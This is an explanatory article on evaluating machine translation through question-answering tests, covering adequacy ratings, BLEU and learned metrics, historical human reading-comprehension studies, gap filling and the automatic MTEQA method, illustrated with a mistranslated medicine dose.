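# Evaluating translations by question answering

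## How a question test of a translation works

People who build or buy translation systems use translation evaluation to find out how good the translations are. The original document is the source text, and the translation being evaluated is the candidate translation. Evaluators often compare the candidate with a reference translation, usually made by a professional. They have long distinguished fluency, meaning how well a translation reads, from adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning it conveys. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes adequacy as a relation between two texts. A fluent translation can omit content, reverse who did what to whom or change a name, and nobody can tell without looking at the source.

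There are two main ways to measure adequacy. One is to ask people to rate it, or to train a program to predict their ratings. The other is a reading test, in which one person writes questions about the source text, another answers them from the translation alone, and an examiner compares those answers with the correct ones.

An invented Spanish medicine label helps to compare the two. It reads "Tome 10 miligramos cada 12 horas durante 5 días, sin alcohol." The candidate translation is "Take 100 milligrams every 12 hours for 5 days, without alcohol." The English is flawless, but the dose is ten times too high.

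### Adequacy scores

An adequacy score rates how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. The simplest way to get one is direct assessment. In the form that *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes, a bilingual annotator sees the source text and the candidate translation, then moves a slider between 0 ("not at all") and 100 ("perfectly") to show how accurately the translation conveys the source. Annotators who know only the target language can compare the candidate with a reference translation instead. Because some annotators rate more harshly than others, evaluation organisers rescale each annotator's scores before averaging them for each system. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that the organisers of the 2019 contest of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, typically gathered 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where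 they had enough annotators.

A single number doesn't show what went wrong, but in error annotation, annotators mark the faulty parts of a translation and grade how serious each one is. The most detailed scheme in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. In the version set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a professional translator assigns each error a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. A translation loses 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a trivial slip of punctuation. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the power to tell them apart. They also dropped the "critical" grade that many MQM schemes place above "major", because what counts as critical often depends on the context. Under their rules,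 a translation with the tenfold overdose would presumably lose 5 points for it, the same as for a bad grammatical error.

The extra labour changes results. In the English–German part of WMT's 2020 contest, one of three human translations ranked last in the official ratings among the ten entries that Freitag and colleagues compared. Their MQM annotators ranked all three at the top.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is a faster compromise. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then set a slider from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. For a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside," their tutorial teaches annotators to give "The dog walked outside" 80 and "The dog stayed inside" 20. Annotators typically took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 under MQM. MQM and ESA scores also count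 faults of grammar and style, so they measure fluency as well as adequacy.

Annotators can miss many errors. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in 56%, although ESA annotators gave the altered version a lower score 86% of the time. An extra zero in a dose is much harder to spot than random words.

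Annotators also do not agree closely with one another. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators several translations of the same document side by side. Two annotators scoring the same translation differed by an average of 17 points out of 100 when they saw three translations at once, and by 20 points when they saw only one. WMT (2026) nonetheless used the side-by-side method, with three translations at a time, to collect the human scores that automatic metrics had to predict in that year's contest.

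Automatic metrics exist because human ratings are slow and expensive. One of them, BLEU, needs only a reference translation to score a candidate. As described in *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), it calculates what share of the candidate's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. It caps the credit for repeated sequences, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the candidate is too short.

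Suppose the reference for the medicine label is "Take 10 milligrams every 12 hours for 5 days, without alcohol." Ignoring punctuation, the overdose translation shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, 8 of 10 pairs, 7 of 9 triples and 6 of 8 runs of four, so its BLEU score is about 0.81 out of 1. A correct translation could use different words: "Take 10 mg every twelve hours for five days, without alcohol." It shares no run of four words with the reference, so it scores 0 unless the program smooths the counts, as programs commonly do for single sentences. BLEU is more reliable over a large set of texts, but it still penalises correct translations that depart from the reference's wording.

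A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings to score new translations. Well-known examples are COMET, xCOMET and MetricX. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe COMET-22, whose training data include direct assessments from WMT's 2017 to 2019 contests. It takes the source, the candidate and the reference as input. The related metric CometKiwi is used for quality estimation, the automatic scoring of a translation against its source without a reference.

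General-purpose language models now compete with these specialised ones. In the contest Lavie and colleagues report, large language models were best at judging which translation system was better overall, but simpler programs that compare the candidate with a reference did better on individual segments. Cohere, a developer of language models, reports in *North Small Translate* (2026) that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human judgement well, so it uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately. Human judgements are themselves an unreliable standard. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, examined MQM scores from a 2023 contest and found that agreement, even between human annotators, was well below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions.

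### The four steps of a question test

Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, make the more basic objection that ratings record opinions about quality, when the point may be whether readers can use the text. Researchers have therefore given people reading tests on machine-translated texts since at least 1993, and language models can now do much of the work.

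A question writer composes questions that the source text answers. Someone then determines the correct answers from the source text or a reference translation. Next, an answerer who sees only the candidate translation answers the same questions. Finally, a marker compares each answer with the correct one. The question score is the average agreement over all the questions. A person or a model can fill any of these roles.

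Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, put this into a formula for TREQA, their system for testing translations of literature:

M(ŷ, r) = (1/|Q|) Σ ρ(QA(ŷ, q), QA(r, q))

Here ŷ is the candidate translation and r is the text that supplies the correct answers, either the source or a reference. Q is the set of questions, |Q| is how many there are, and q is any one of them. QA(ŷ, q) is the answerer's answer to q after reading the candidate, and QA(r, q) is the same answerer's answer after reading r. The marker, ρ, takes the two answers and returns a number for how well they agree, such as 1 for full agreement and 0 for none. Σ adds these numbers up over every question in Q, and dividing by |Q| gives their average, M, which is the question score.

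Fernandes and colleagues treat Q as a sample of all the questions one could ask about r, so the score is only an estimate, and a poor sample can make it badly wrong. If the questions cover the interval, the duration and the alcohol but not the dose, the overdose translation gets a perfect score.

The formula also assumes that the answerer reads perfectly, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If so, any disagreement between the two answers must come from the texts. But a real answerer can misread a good translation, which then loses marks for the answerer's mistake. An answerer can also give the right answer despite an error in the translation. For example, a model that knows the usual dose of a drug might answer "10 milligrams" when the translation has "100 milligrams". If the answerer misreads both texts in the same way, the two wrong answers agree and the translation gets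 full marks.

### Marking the medicine label

Even with a perfect answerer, the result of the test depends heavily on the marker ρ. The two traditional markers come from research on reading tests for computers, and *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 reading-test questions, defines both. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 treats each answer as a bag of words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the given answer's words that occur in the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the given one. Both markers ignore punctuation and articles.

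Here are four questions about the label, with the answers a careful reader would get from the overdose translation and from the correct but reworded one. The numbers in brackets are the exact-match score and then the F1 score.

| Question | Correct answer | Overdose translation | Reworded translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should the patient take each time? | 10 milligrams | 100 milligrams (0; 0.5) | 10 mg (0; 0.5) |
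| How often? | every 12 hours | every 12 hours (1; 1) | every twelve hours (0; 0.67) |
| For how long? | 5 days | 5 days (1; 1) | five days (0; 0.5) |
| What should the patient avoid? | alcohol | alcohol (1; 1) | alcohol (1; 1) |
| Question score | | 0.75; 0.875 | 0.25; 0.67 |

The overdose translation gets three of the four answers right, so its exact match score is 0.75. Its F1 score is 0.875, because "10 milligrams" and "100 milligrams" share one of their two words, which earns the wrong dose half a mark. The same error would earn 0.83 in a longer answer, because "100 milligrams by mouth with water" shares five of its six words with "10 milligrams by mouth with water".

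Exact match marks the overdose wrong, but it also gives 0 to "10 mg", "every twelve hours" and "five days", which are all correct, so it isn't a safe choice. Both markers give the dangerous translation a higher score than the correct one. The marks for the dose are the same in both columns, so neither marker distinguishes a tenfold error from an abbreviation.

The same problem occurs with real data. When *SQuAD* tested people on its own questions, they scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) had people judge computer-generated answers that did not exactly match the correct answer, and the judges accepted 55% of them as equivalent. F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score. In one of their examples,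 the correct answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", a statement about classes of computing problems. The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84, although it means something different.

A marker that judges meaning, whether a person or a good model, would give the overdose translation 0.75 and the reworded one 1. This ranks them correctly, but the average still counts a tenfold overdose as no worse than a mistake about the number of days. With twenty questions and one wrong answer, the score would be 0.95. The separate answers are more useful than the average here, and Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) note in *ASKQE* that an evaluator could show users the questions on which the answers differ. A patient who saw "10 milligrams" beside "100 milligrams" would notice the problem without a score.

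### Where the designs differ

Besides the choice of marker, question tests differ in whether people or language models write and answer the questions. Reading tests with people are expensive because professionals have to write the questions and somebody often has to mark the answers by hand. Language models make the test cheap enough to run on thousands of texts, but they make errors of their own. Tests also differ in whether the question writer may see the candidate translations. A model that has seen them can write "candidate-aware" questions about the points where they disagree. A writer who had both English versions of the label, for example, would be unlikely to leave out a question about the dose.

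The questions can come from a reference translation or from the source text. A reference keeps everything in one language, which makes the answers easier to compare, but someone has to produce it, and it reflects its translator's choices. If the source is ambiguous and the reference settles on one reading, a question from the reference can penalise a candidate that faithfully kept the ambiguity. Questions from the source avoid these problems and make the test a form of quality estimation, but the expected answers then come from a text in one language and the candidate's answers from a text in another, which makes them harder to compare.

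Backtranslation, translating the candidate back into the source language, is one way around that difficulty, because the answerer can then read both texts in the same language. Ki and colleagues chose it because a model answering in English from English text is likely to be more accurate than one working across languages. The second translation can introduce its own errors, but Ki and colleagues argue that a good system is unlikely to hide a mistake when translating back and will at worst add one, which would make the test too cautious. That seems plausible for the label, since "100 milligrams" would almost certainly come back as "100 miligramos".

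Questions can also be open or multiple-choice. Open questions need a marker. Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key, but somebody has to write the wrong options. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) proposes a test for sign language translation with four wrong options per question, so blind guessing would score about 0.2. The wrong options also affect which translation errors the test can detect. If "100 milligrams" is among the options for the dose, a reader of the overdose translation will choose it and lose the mark. If the options are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 milligrams, that reader may take the extra zero for a misprint and correctly choose 10.

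## Human readers answering questions about machine-translated texts

Before language models could do so, people wrote, answered and marked the questions. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, tested engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories on eight passages from a Russian engineering journal, using IBM's machine translation and a published human translation. Two electrical engineers wrote 41 multiple-choice questions from the Russian, with four options each. A group of 27 people who answered without reading the passages got 14.6 right on average, compared with the 10.25 expected from guessing, because they already knew some of the answers.

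Another 64 engineers each read four passages in human translation and four in machine translation, then answered questions from memory. On a scale of 41 questions, they averaged 32.7 correct answers after the human translations and 28.4 after the machine translations. When a group of 32 could look back at the passages while answering, the gap shrank to 34.1 against 32.2 and was no longer statistically significant. Measured from the baseline of 14.6, the machine translations raised this group's score about 90% as much as the human translations did.

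Readers' opinions were much harsher. In the test from memory, 87% of those asked called the human translations adequate in themselves, but only 10% said so of the machine translations. This is probably partly because the machine translations took more effort to read, at 4.6 minutes per passage compared with 3.7 for the human translations. Question scores don't reflect that extra effort if the reader still finds the answer.

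### Twenty years of borrowed exams and home-made quizzes

In the 1990s the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) evaluated machine translation with comprehension questions as well as ratings of adequacy and fluency. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes a first design, from 1992, that failed. ARPA was funding systems that translated from different languages and wanted to compare them directly, so professional translators put English news articles into each source language, the systems translated them back into English, and readers answered questions about the content. But if a fact was missing, nobody could tell whether the system or the human translator had lost it. The organisers kept the questions and switched to texts originally written in the foreign languages.

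In January 1994, 30 evaluators answered six questions on each passage and then rated the same passages. Of the three fully automatic systems that translated from Japanese, LINGSTAT had the best comprehension score (0.509 out of 1) but the worst scores for adequacy (0.147) and fluency (0.114). With only 120 answers per system, chance could explain much of that result. Comprehension scores also separated the systems far less clearly than the ratings did. White and colleagues divided the variance between the systems' average scores by the average variance within each system's scores, so a higher ratio means clearer differences. The ratio was about 7.5 for fluency, 4.9 for adequacy and 0.76 for comprehension. They collected five times as many answers for the next round.

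Writing good questions takes skill, so some researchers borrowed exams instead. Tomita, Shirai and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluation of MT Systems by TOEFL*, took reading passages from a guide to TOEFL, the English test for foreign students, and ran them through three commercial English–Japanese systems. They translated the questions by hand and gave them to 60 Japanese students with the machine-translated passages. Two students who answered the same 30 questions using the same system's output got 28 and 19 right. Many students found the garbled text painful to read and didn't try very hard. Scores rose markedly in a second round with prizes, and Tomita and colleagues credited most of the rise to the prizes.

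They also found that readers can sometimes match words without understanding them. One passage was about the bacterium *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*. The name stayed in English in both the machine translation and the hand-translated question, which helped students pick the right option.

An exam can also supply a pass mark. Jones, Gibson and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Human Readability of Machine Generated Text*, adapted the US Defense Department's Arabic proficiency test by replacing the Arabic passages with machine translations for native English speakers to read. Passing a level required 70% at that level and every level below it. The readers passed Level 2 of the government's scale but not Level 3. They also failed Level 2 when the input was Arabic speech, which a program transcribed with a word error rate of 27.3% before translation. A pass mark is more useful to a buyer than a ranking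 of systems, although Jones and colleagues had yet to study how well it predicted performance on real tasks.

Berka, Černý and Bojar (2011), in *Quiz-Based Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used yes/no questions so that answers could be marked automatically. They collected 132 English texts of one to three sentences and wrote three questions in Czech about each. For a text that tells visitors to follow the red arrows to a registration desk, one question is whether the arrows are green. A review before the test changed 78 of the 396 answers in the key, 66 of them in substance, and removed eight questions.

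Eighteen volunteers answered 79.5% of the questions correctly from the output of four English–Czech systems. The systems' ranking by quiz score did not match the official ranking from WMT's 2010 contest. TectoMT, last of the four in the contest, came first in the quiz with 81.5%, but the top three systems were within 1.5 points of one another, so their order means little. CU-Bojar's result is stronger evidence that the rankings differ, because it was second in the contest but finished four points behind the others in the quiz.

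The 79.5% score is hard to interpret. Someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 51%. No volunteers read a human translation, so the share of wrong answers due to the translation systems is unknown. Some were certainly due to the readers. Two volunteers answering the same question agreed 74.2% of the time, and one who repeated the quiz two months later gave the same answer as before 78.9% of the time.

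A human translation serves as a control because it shows how many questions readers miss even when the text is good. *Eye Tracking as a Tool for Machine Translation Error Analysis* (Stymne, Danielsson and colleagues, 2012) compared a human translation with the output of three systems. In the study, 33 students read European Parliament texts in Swedish and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Surprisingly, readers of the system called Large got 67.25% right, while readers of the human translation got 64.5%. But the students were less confident of their correct answers after reading Large, and they rated its fluency at 4.16 out of 8, against 5.56 for the human translation.

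Readers gave 99 answers for each translation, so the machine's lead was about three answers. Stymne and colleagues found no significant difference among the four translations, and the test was too small to show that any was better. Readers of the human translation, which served as the control, missed more than a third of the questions. Without that control, a researcher might have blamed the translation systems for every question that readers of the machine translations missed.

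### German texts for language learners

Scarton and Specia (2016), in *A Reading Comprehension Corpus for Machine Translation Evaluation*, built a larger test with open questions, which they preferred because readers can guess the answers to multiple-choice ones. They started from CREG, a collection of German texts and reading questions that experts had made to assess learners of German. They shortened or split long texts and dropped those with fewer than three questions, which left 108 documents averaging 372 words and almost nine questions each.

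Four systems translated the documents in the CREG-mt-eval collection into English in December 2015: Google Translate, Bing Translator, Systran, and a basic system built with Moses, a free toolkit for statistical translation. A professional translated all the questions and correct answers, and 36 of the documents also got a professional translation as a control.

Which of two machine translations looks better can depend on the questions readers have to answer. One German document advertises a flat with a bathroom, a guest toilet, a kitchen and a living room on the ground floor, and another bathroom and two more rooms down the stairs. Google's translation puts the kitchen "downstairs" and then reads "The stairs are a further bathroom with shower", so a reader asked to name two rooms on the ground floor can't be sure which ones count. Another machine translation keeps "on the ground floor" but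 garbles the last sentence, which says that the flat suits people who want good transport links and a family neighbourhood. Its readers would have trouble answering "For whom is this apartment ideal?"

The questions fall into three types. Literal questions (79%) ask for something the text states, such as a name or a date. Reorganisation questions (12%) require the reader to combine information from different parts of the text. Inference questions (9%) also require knowledge of the world. One example is "How many rooms are in the basement?", about an advertisement that never mentions a basement, so the reader has to work out that the stairs lead down to one.

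Forcada, Scarton, Specia and colleagues ran the test on the 36 documents that had a professional translation. Each document had five English versions, making 180 texts. Thirty fluent English speakers from the University of Sheffield each read six texts and answered three to five questions per text, in return for a £10 gift voucher. They never saw the German originals, but they could search the English text while answering.

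A complete, correct answer earned 1 mark. An answer that added something wrong earned 0.75, one that left out something important earned 0.5, one that did both earned 0.25, and a wrong or missing answer earned 0. For the ground-floor question, "the kitchen" alone would presumably get 0.5, and "the kitchen, the bathroom and a bedroom" 0.75. A formula then combined the marks into a score for the document:

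f = α · (1/Nₗ) Σ lₖ + β · (1/Nᵣ) Σ rₖ + γ · (1/Nᵢ) Σ iₖ

Here lₖ, rₖ and iₖ are the marks for each literal, reorganisation and inference question, and Nₗ, Nᵣ and Nᵢ are the numbers of questions of each type. Each term is the average mark for one type, multiplied by a weight. Forcada and colleagues tried three sets of weights. The "simple" score sets α, β and γ to 1, the "weighted" score sets them to 1, 2 and 3 because inference questions should be hardest, and the "literal" score counts only the literal questions. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, which requires dividing f by the sum of the weights.

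Suppose a reader earns 1, 1 and 0.5 on three literal questions, 0.5 on a reorganisation question and 0 on an inference question. The averages for the three question types are 0.83, 0.5 and 0. The simple score is (0.83 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.44, the weighted score is (0.83 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0)/6 = 0.31, and the literal score is 0.83. With so few questions per document, a single inference question can greatly lower the simple and weighted scores.

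Averaged over the 36 documents, the choice of weights made little difference:

| Translation | BLEU | Simple | Weighted | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.872 |
| Google | 0.306 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.776 |
| Bing | 0.281 | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.734 |
| Systran | 0.203 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.701 |
| Moses | 0.241 | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.608 |

All four systems are long out of date, and their ranking is now only of historical interest. The control is the most instructive row, because readers of the professional translation scored only 0.813 out of 1, so nearly a fifth of the marks were lost for reasons other than machine translation. Google's 0.753 was 93% of the professional translation's score. The literal questions separated the professional translation from the machine translations most clearly, by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.129 for the simple score,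 presumably because harder questions add difficulty unrelated to the translation.

Moses had a higher BLEU score than Systran. Readers learned more from Systran's output, but that difference was not statistically significant. The reading result fits BLEU's known tendency to give low scores to rule-based systems that people rated well, since Systran was partly rule-based.

Among the machine translation systems, the only significant difference was between Google and Moses. The professional translation was clearly better than Moses, but on some scores it was indistinguishable from Google, Bing or Systran. There was too little data to detect a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the machines matched the professional translation.

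Each of the 180 texts had a single reader, so if Google's version of a document scores higher than Bing's, the translation may be better or the reader may have been more careful. Tomita's two students were 30 percentage points apart on the same questions and the same system, while Google and Moses were only 16 points apart in this study. Averaging over 36 documents cancels some of this variation, but with four questions per document, each answer is worth a quarter of the document's marks.

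Scarton and Specia measured how much readers differ by giving some questionnaires to five readers each. They calculated agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.58 across questionnaires, averaging 0.32 for texts translated by Moses and 0.21 for the professional translations. Kappa can be low even when nearly everyone answers correctly, because chance agreement is then high, so the professional translations were not necessarily confusing. But people reading the same English clearly performed differently, and a test with one reader per text can't separate differences between readers from differences between translations.

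Macken and Ghyselen (2018) followed up with more readers in *Measuring Comprehension and User Perception of Neural Machine Translated Texts*, but the results were still inconclusive. They had a student translator, Google Translate and DeepL translate three English texts from CREG-mt-eval into Dutch, and at least 21 people read each version. Readers rated the human translation clearest for all three texts, at 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 against 3.1 to 3.5 for the machine translations, but its readers answered the questions best for only one text. DeepL's readers did best on the other two.

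Macken and Ghyselen hid the text while people answered, and they suspected that they had tested memory more than comprehension. Perhaps a faulty text takes more effort to read, so people remember it better. In Pfafflin's study, by contrast, machine translations did worse against human ones when readers had to answer from memory. Either way, a test of what a translation conveys should probably let readers see the text while they answer.

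### Filling gaps instead of answering questions

Forcada and colleagues used the same documents to test gap filling, a cheaper substitute that needs nobody to write questions or mark answers. A program removes words from a sentence of the professional translation, and a reader fills the gaps with the machine translation as a hint. For the medicine label, the sentence might be "Take ____ milligrams every 12 hours", which tests the same information as asking how much to take. A reader with the overdose translation would write "100" and get it wrong. The score is the share of gaps that readers fill correctly.

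The choice of gaps matters because readers can guess many missing words. For each possible gap, the program used a simple language model to calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that word x belongs there and Σ adds over the whole vocabulary. H is 0 if only one word is possible and 3 if eight words are equally likely. The program put gaps where H was highest and skipped function words such as "the", so that readers would have to rely on the hint.

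Each of 60 readers completed one sentence from every document, at about a minute per sentence. Some sentences had no hint, and the others came with either the matching machine-translated sentence or the whole machine-translated document. Every pairing of a document and a system got 12 attempts, compared with one reader in the reading test. These were the success rates, first with only the exact word counted as correct and then with common synonyms allowed:

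| Hint | Exact word only | Synonyms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| Google | 59.2% | 75.7% |
| Systran | 56.9% | 76.5% |
| Moses | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| No hint | 22.5% | 32.2% |

Readers could fill more than twice the share of gaps when they had a machine translation as a hint. For high-entropy gaps alone, the rate tripled from 19.3% without a hint. Readers did no better when shown the whole document (58.3%) than when shown one sentence (59.5%).

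The exact-word column, like the exact-match marker, counts other correct words as wrong. Allowing 124 frequent substitutions raised the average score with a hint from 58.2% to 75.5% and made the differences between systems clearer. With exact words only, Bing was significantly better than Moses and Systran. With synonyms, Google and Systran were also significantly better than Moses. But one of the researchers had to decide which substitutions kept the meaning, so the method again needed some manual marking.

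Both methods put Moses last, but they disagreed about the best system, and their scores for individual documents correlated only weakly. To explain this, Forcada and colleagues note that each text had only one reader in the reading test, and that gap filling looks at one sentence while the questions cover the document. Gap filling is also most like a literal question, so it can't test whether a reader could combine facts from different paragraphs. The gap-filling experiment measured how well readers do with no translation, but not how well they would do with a second good one. The reading test included a professional translation but did not test readers without any translation. Pfafflin had measured both conditions in 1965.

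### The cost of writers and markers

Reading tests never became the standard way to evaluate translation systems, mainly because people had to write the questions and mark the answers. Pfafflin had already noted that asking readers to judge single sentences as clear or unclear took less preparation and might be more sensitive to differences between translations. In 2018 the official method at WMT still had people rate or rank translations, and ratings are easy to crowdsource.

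The German test took a lot of work even though its questions did not have to be written. Professional translators had to translate about 950 questions and their answers, as well as the 36 control documents, and Scarton and Specia marked every answer by hand. Using five readers per text to average out some of the differences between people would have meant 900 readings and between 2,700 and 4,500 open answers to mark. Gap filling removed most of that labour but still took about 36 hours of readers' time to compare four systems on 36 sentences. Every new text also needs new questions, so developers who wanted to test a system after each change used BLEU, which takes almost no effort to rerun.

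## MTEQA: questions made from a reference translation

The first fully automatic question-answering test for translations took its method from research on summaries. Programs that summarise news articles write fluent sentences, but some of them are false. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) quote a summary that reads "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898", when the article gives that date as her birthday. Their program picks out the names and noun phrases in a summary, uses a language model to turn each one into a question, and uses a second model to look for the answer in the article. If the article gives a different answer, the summary is probably wrong. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) describe a similar program, QAGS, which answers each question from both the summary and the article. On summaries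 of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgements of accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best metric that counts shared words reached 0.30.

FEQA and QAGS use questions only about what a summary contains, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A translation should not leave anything out, so *Just Ask! Evaluating Machine Translation by Asking and Answering Questions* (Krubiński, Ghadery et al., 2021) introduced MTEQA, a metric that takes its questions from a reference translation and looks for the answers in the candidate.

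### From reference to score

MTEQA uses one language model, a version of T5 already fine-tuned on SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions, for everything except scoring. T5 picks out phrases in each reference sentence that could serve as answers and writes a question for each one. It then takes the question and the machine translation and extracts the words that seem to answer the question. A string-comparison formula scores how closely those words match the original phrase. The sentence's score is the average of these scores, and a translation system's score is the average over all its sentences.

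MTEQA uses the phrase that prompted a question as the correct answer, so T5 doesn't have to answer the question from the reference. This saves a step, but it means a bad question can lower a good translation's score. One reference is a photo caption, "Sani Brown Hakim (left) starting in the men's 100m semifinal". From the phrase "the men", T5 wrote "Who is Sani Brown Hakim in the 100m semifinals?" Given a good translation that spelled the name "Hakeem", T5 reasonably answered "Sani Brown Hakeem". MTEQA compared that with "the men", so no translation could have earned the mark. QAGS would have asked the same question about both texts and got nearly the same answer from each.

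MTEQA also assumes that the translation contains an answer to every question. If the answer is missing, T5 copies out other text, which usually earns no credit but could match the expected answer by chance.

### The plum fruit

Krubiński and colleagues explain the method with an example about a gift to Richard, who was ill. The reference reads "Salahudin sent him few Plum fruit which were kept in the snow", and the machine translation reads "Salahuddin sent him some aloof, which was kept in the snow". T5 wrote three questions. The table gives the marks under exact match, word-overlap F1, and chrF, which compares runs of one to six characters instead of whole words. The chrF marks are approximate.

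| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the translation | Exact match | F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did Salahudin send to Richard when he got sick? | Plum fruit | some aloof | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Who sent Richard Plum fruit when he got sick? | Salahudin | Salahuddin | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Where were the Plum fruit kept when Richard got sick? | in the snow | in the snow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

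A person would reject "some aloof" and accept "Salahuddin", for a score of 0.67. Exact match and F1 penalize the extra "d" as heavily as the nonsense answer about the fruit. Krubiński and colleagues point out that when the correct answer is "Tchaikovsky", both formulas give "Tchaikovski" and "Beethoven" the same score. This matters a great deal in translation because names transferred between alphabets often have several acceptable spellings.

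chrF solves the spelling problem but makes others worse. On the medicine label, it would give "100 milligrams" about 0.90 against the correct "10 milligrams", because the two strings share nearly all their characters. The correct abbreviation "10 mg" would get less than 0.2. F1 at least gave both answers the same 0.5. A formula that forgives one extra letter in a name will also forgive one extra zero in a dose.

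### Getting more than two questions per sentence

On its own, T5 extracted few phrases to ask about, an average of 1.76 per segment (a sentence or short paragraph) in the references for translation into English. One sentence reports that spectators at an American football match in Miami Gardens, Florida, caught a cat that had fallen from the stadium's upper deck. T5 generated questions only about what animal they caught and where, so a translation could have got full marks while misstating where the cat fell from. For a German sentence about serving pierogi with fried onions, the German version of the model generated no questions.

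Krubiński and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to find more phrases with conventional language-processing tools. They identified the most common grammatical patterns, such as adjective plus noun or number plus noun, among the answers in a set of reading tests, and extracted every phrase that matched one. They added every name that two name-recognition programs found. This gave 6.98 questions per segment. The questions about the cat now included where it fell from and who caught it.

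The other remedy was to have T5 also write questions about the machine translation and answer them from the reference. The two scores were added together. Questions written from the reference can't reveal something the translation has made up. If a translation of the medicine label added "with food", only a question written from the translation would be likely to cover it. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking facts, describes the same idea in QuestEval, a program that evaluates summaries using questions in both directions.

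To compare the variants, Krubiński and colleagues scored the systems in WMT's 2020 news translation contest and calculated how well the scores correlated with the contest's human ratings. These are the averages over ten languages translated into English:

| Where the questions came from | Exact match | F1 | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases T5 chose in the reference | 0.883 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.887 |
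| The same, plus questions from the translation | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.891 |
| Patterns and names in the reference | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Patterns and names, plus questions from the translation | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.902 |

The basic version used T5's own phrases and F1, and reached 0.893. The best version used patterns, names and chrF, and reached 0.905. BLEU, applied to the whole translations, reached 0.854.

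All sixteen variants lie within 0.022 of one another, so neither the marker nor the number of questions seems to matter much. The correlation for Czech rose from 0.782 to 0.890 between the basic version and the best, which accounts for 0.011 of the 0.012 improvement in the average. Questions written from the translation didn't help, perhaps because systems that add things tend to make other mistakes too, which the reference questions already catch. But correlation across systems is a poor way to find out whether a test detects additions.

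### Why 0.905 says little about a single sentence

Each of these correlations is based on only a few systems, 16 for Chinese and 12 each for Czech and German. Every system has one average human rating and one average MTEQA score, and the correlation measures how close these pairs come to lying on a straight line. With so few pairs, the correlation is imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.90 over 12 systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97.

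A few very bad systems can also inflate the correlation, since almost any metric scores a terrible system below a decent one. In *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) recalculated the correlations without such outliers, and BLEU's fell from 0.985 to 0.778 for German into English. MTEQA's 0.998 for the same language pair includes the outliers, so it is much less impressive than it looks. *Tangled up in BLEU* reports that the organisers of WMT's 2019 contest sometimes found a negative correlation between metrics and human ratings among only the four best systems.

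Averaging hides the errors that matter most to someone with a single text. Suppose luck typically shifts a sentence's score by 0.3, depending on which phrases T5 happens to pick and whether it misreads. Over a test set of 1,000 sentences, these shifts mostly cancel, and the typical error in the average falls to about 0.01. The system's score can be quite accurate even though the score of a single sentence is nearly useless.

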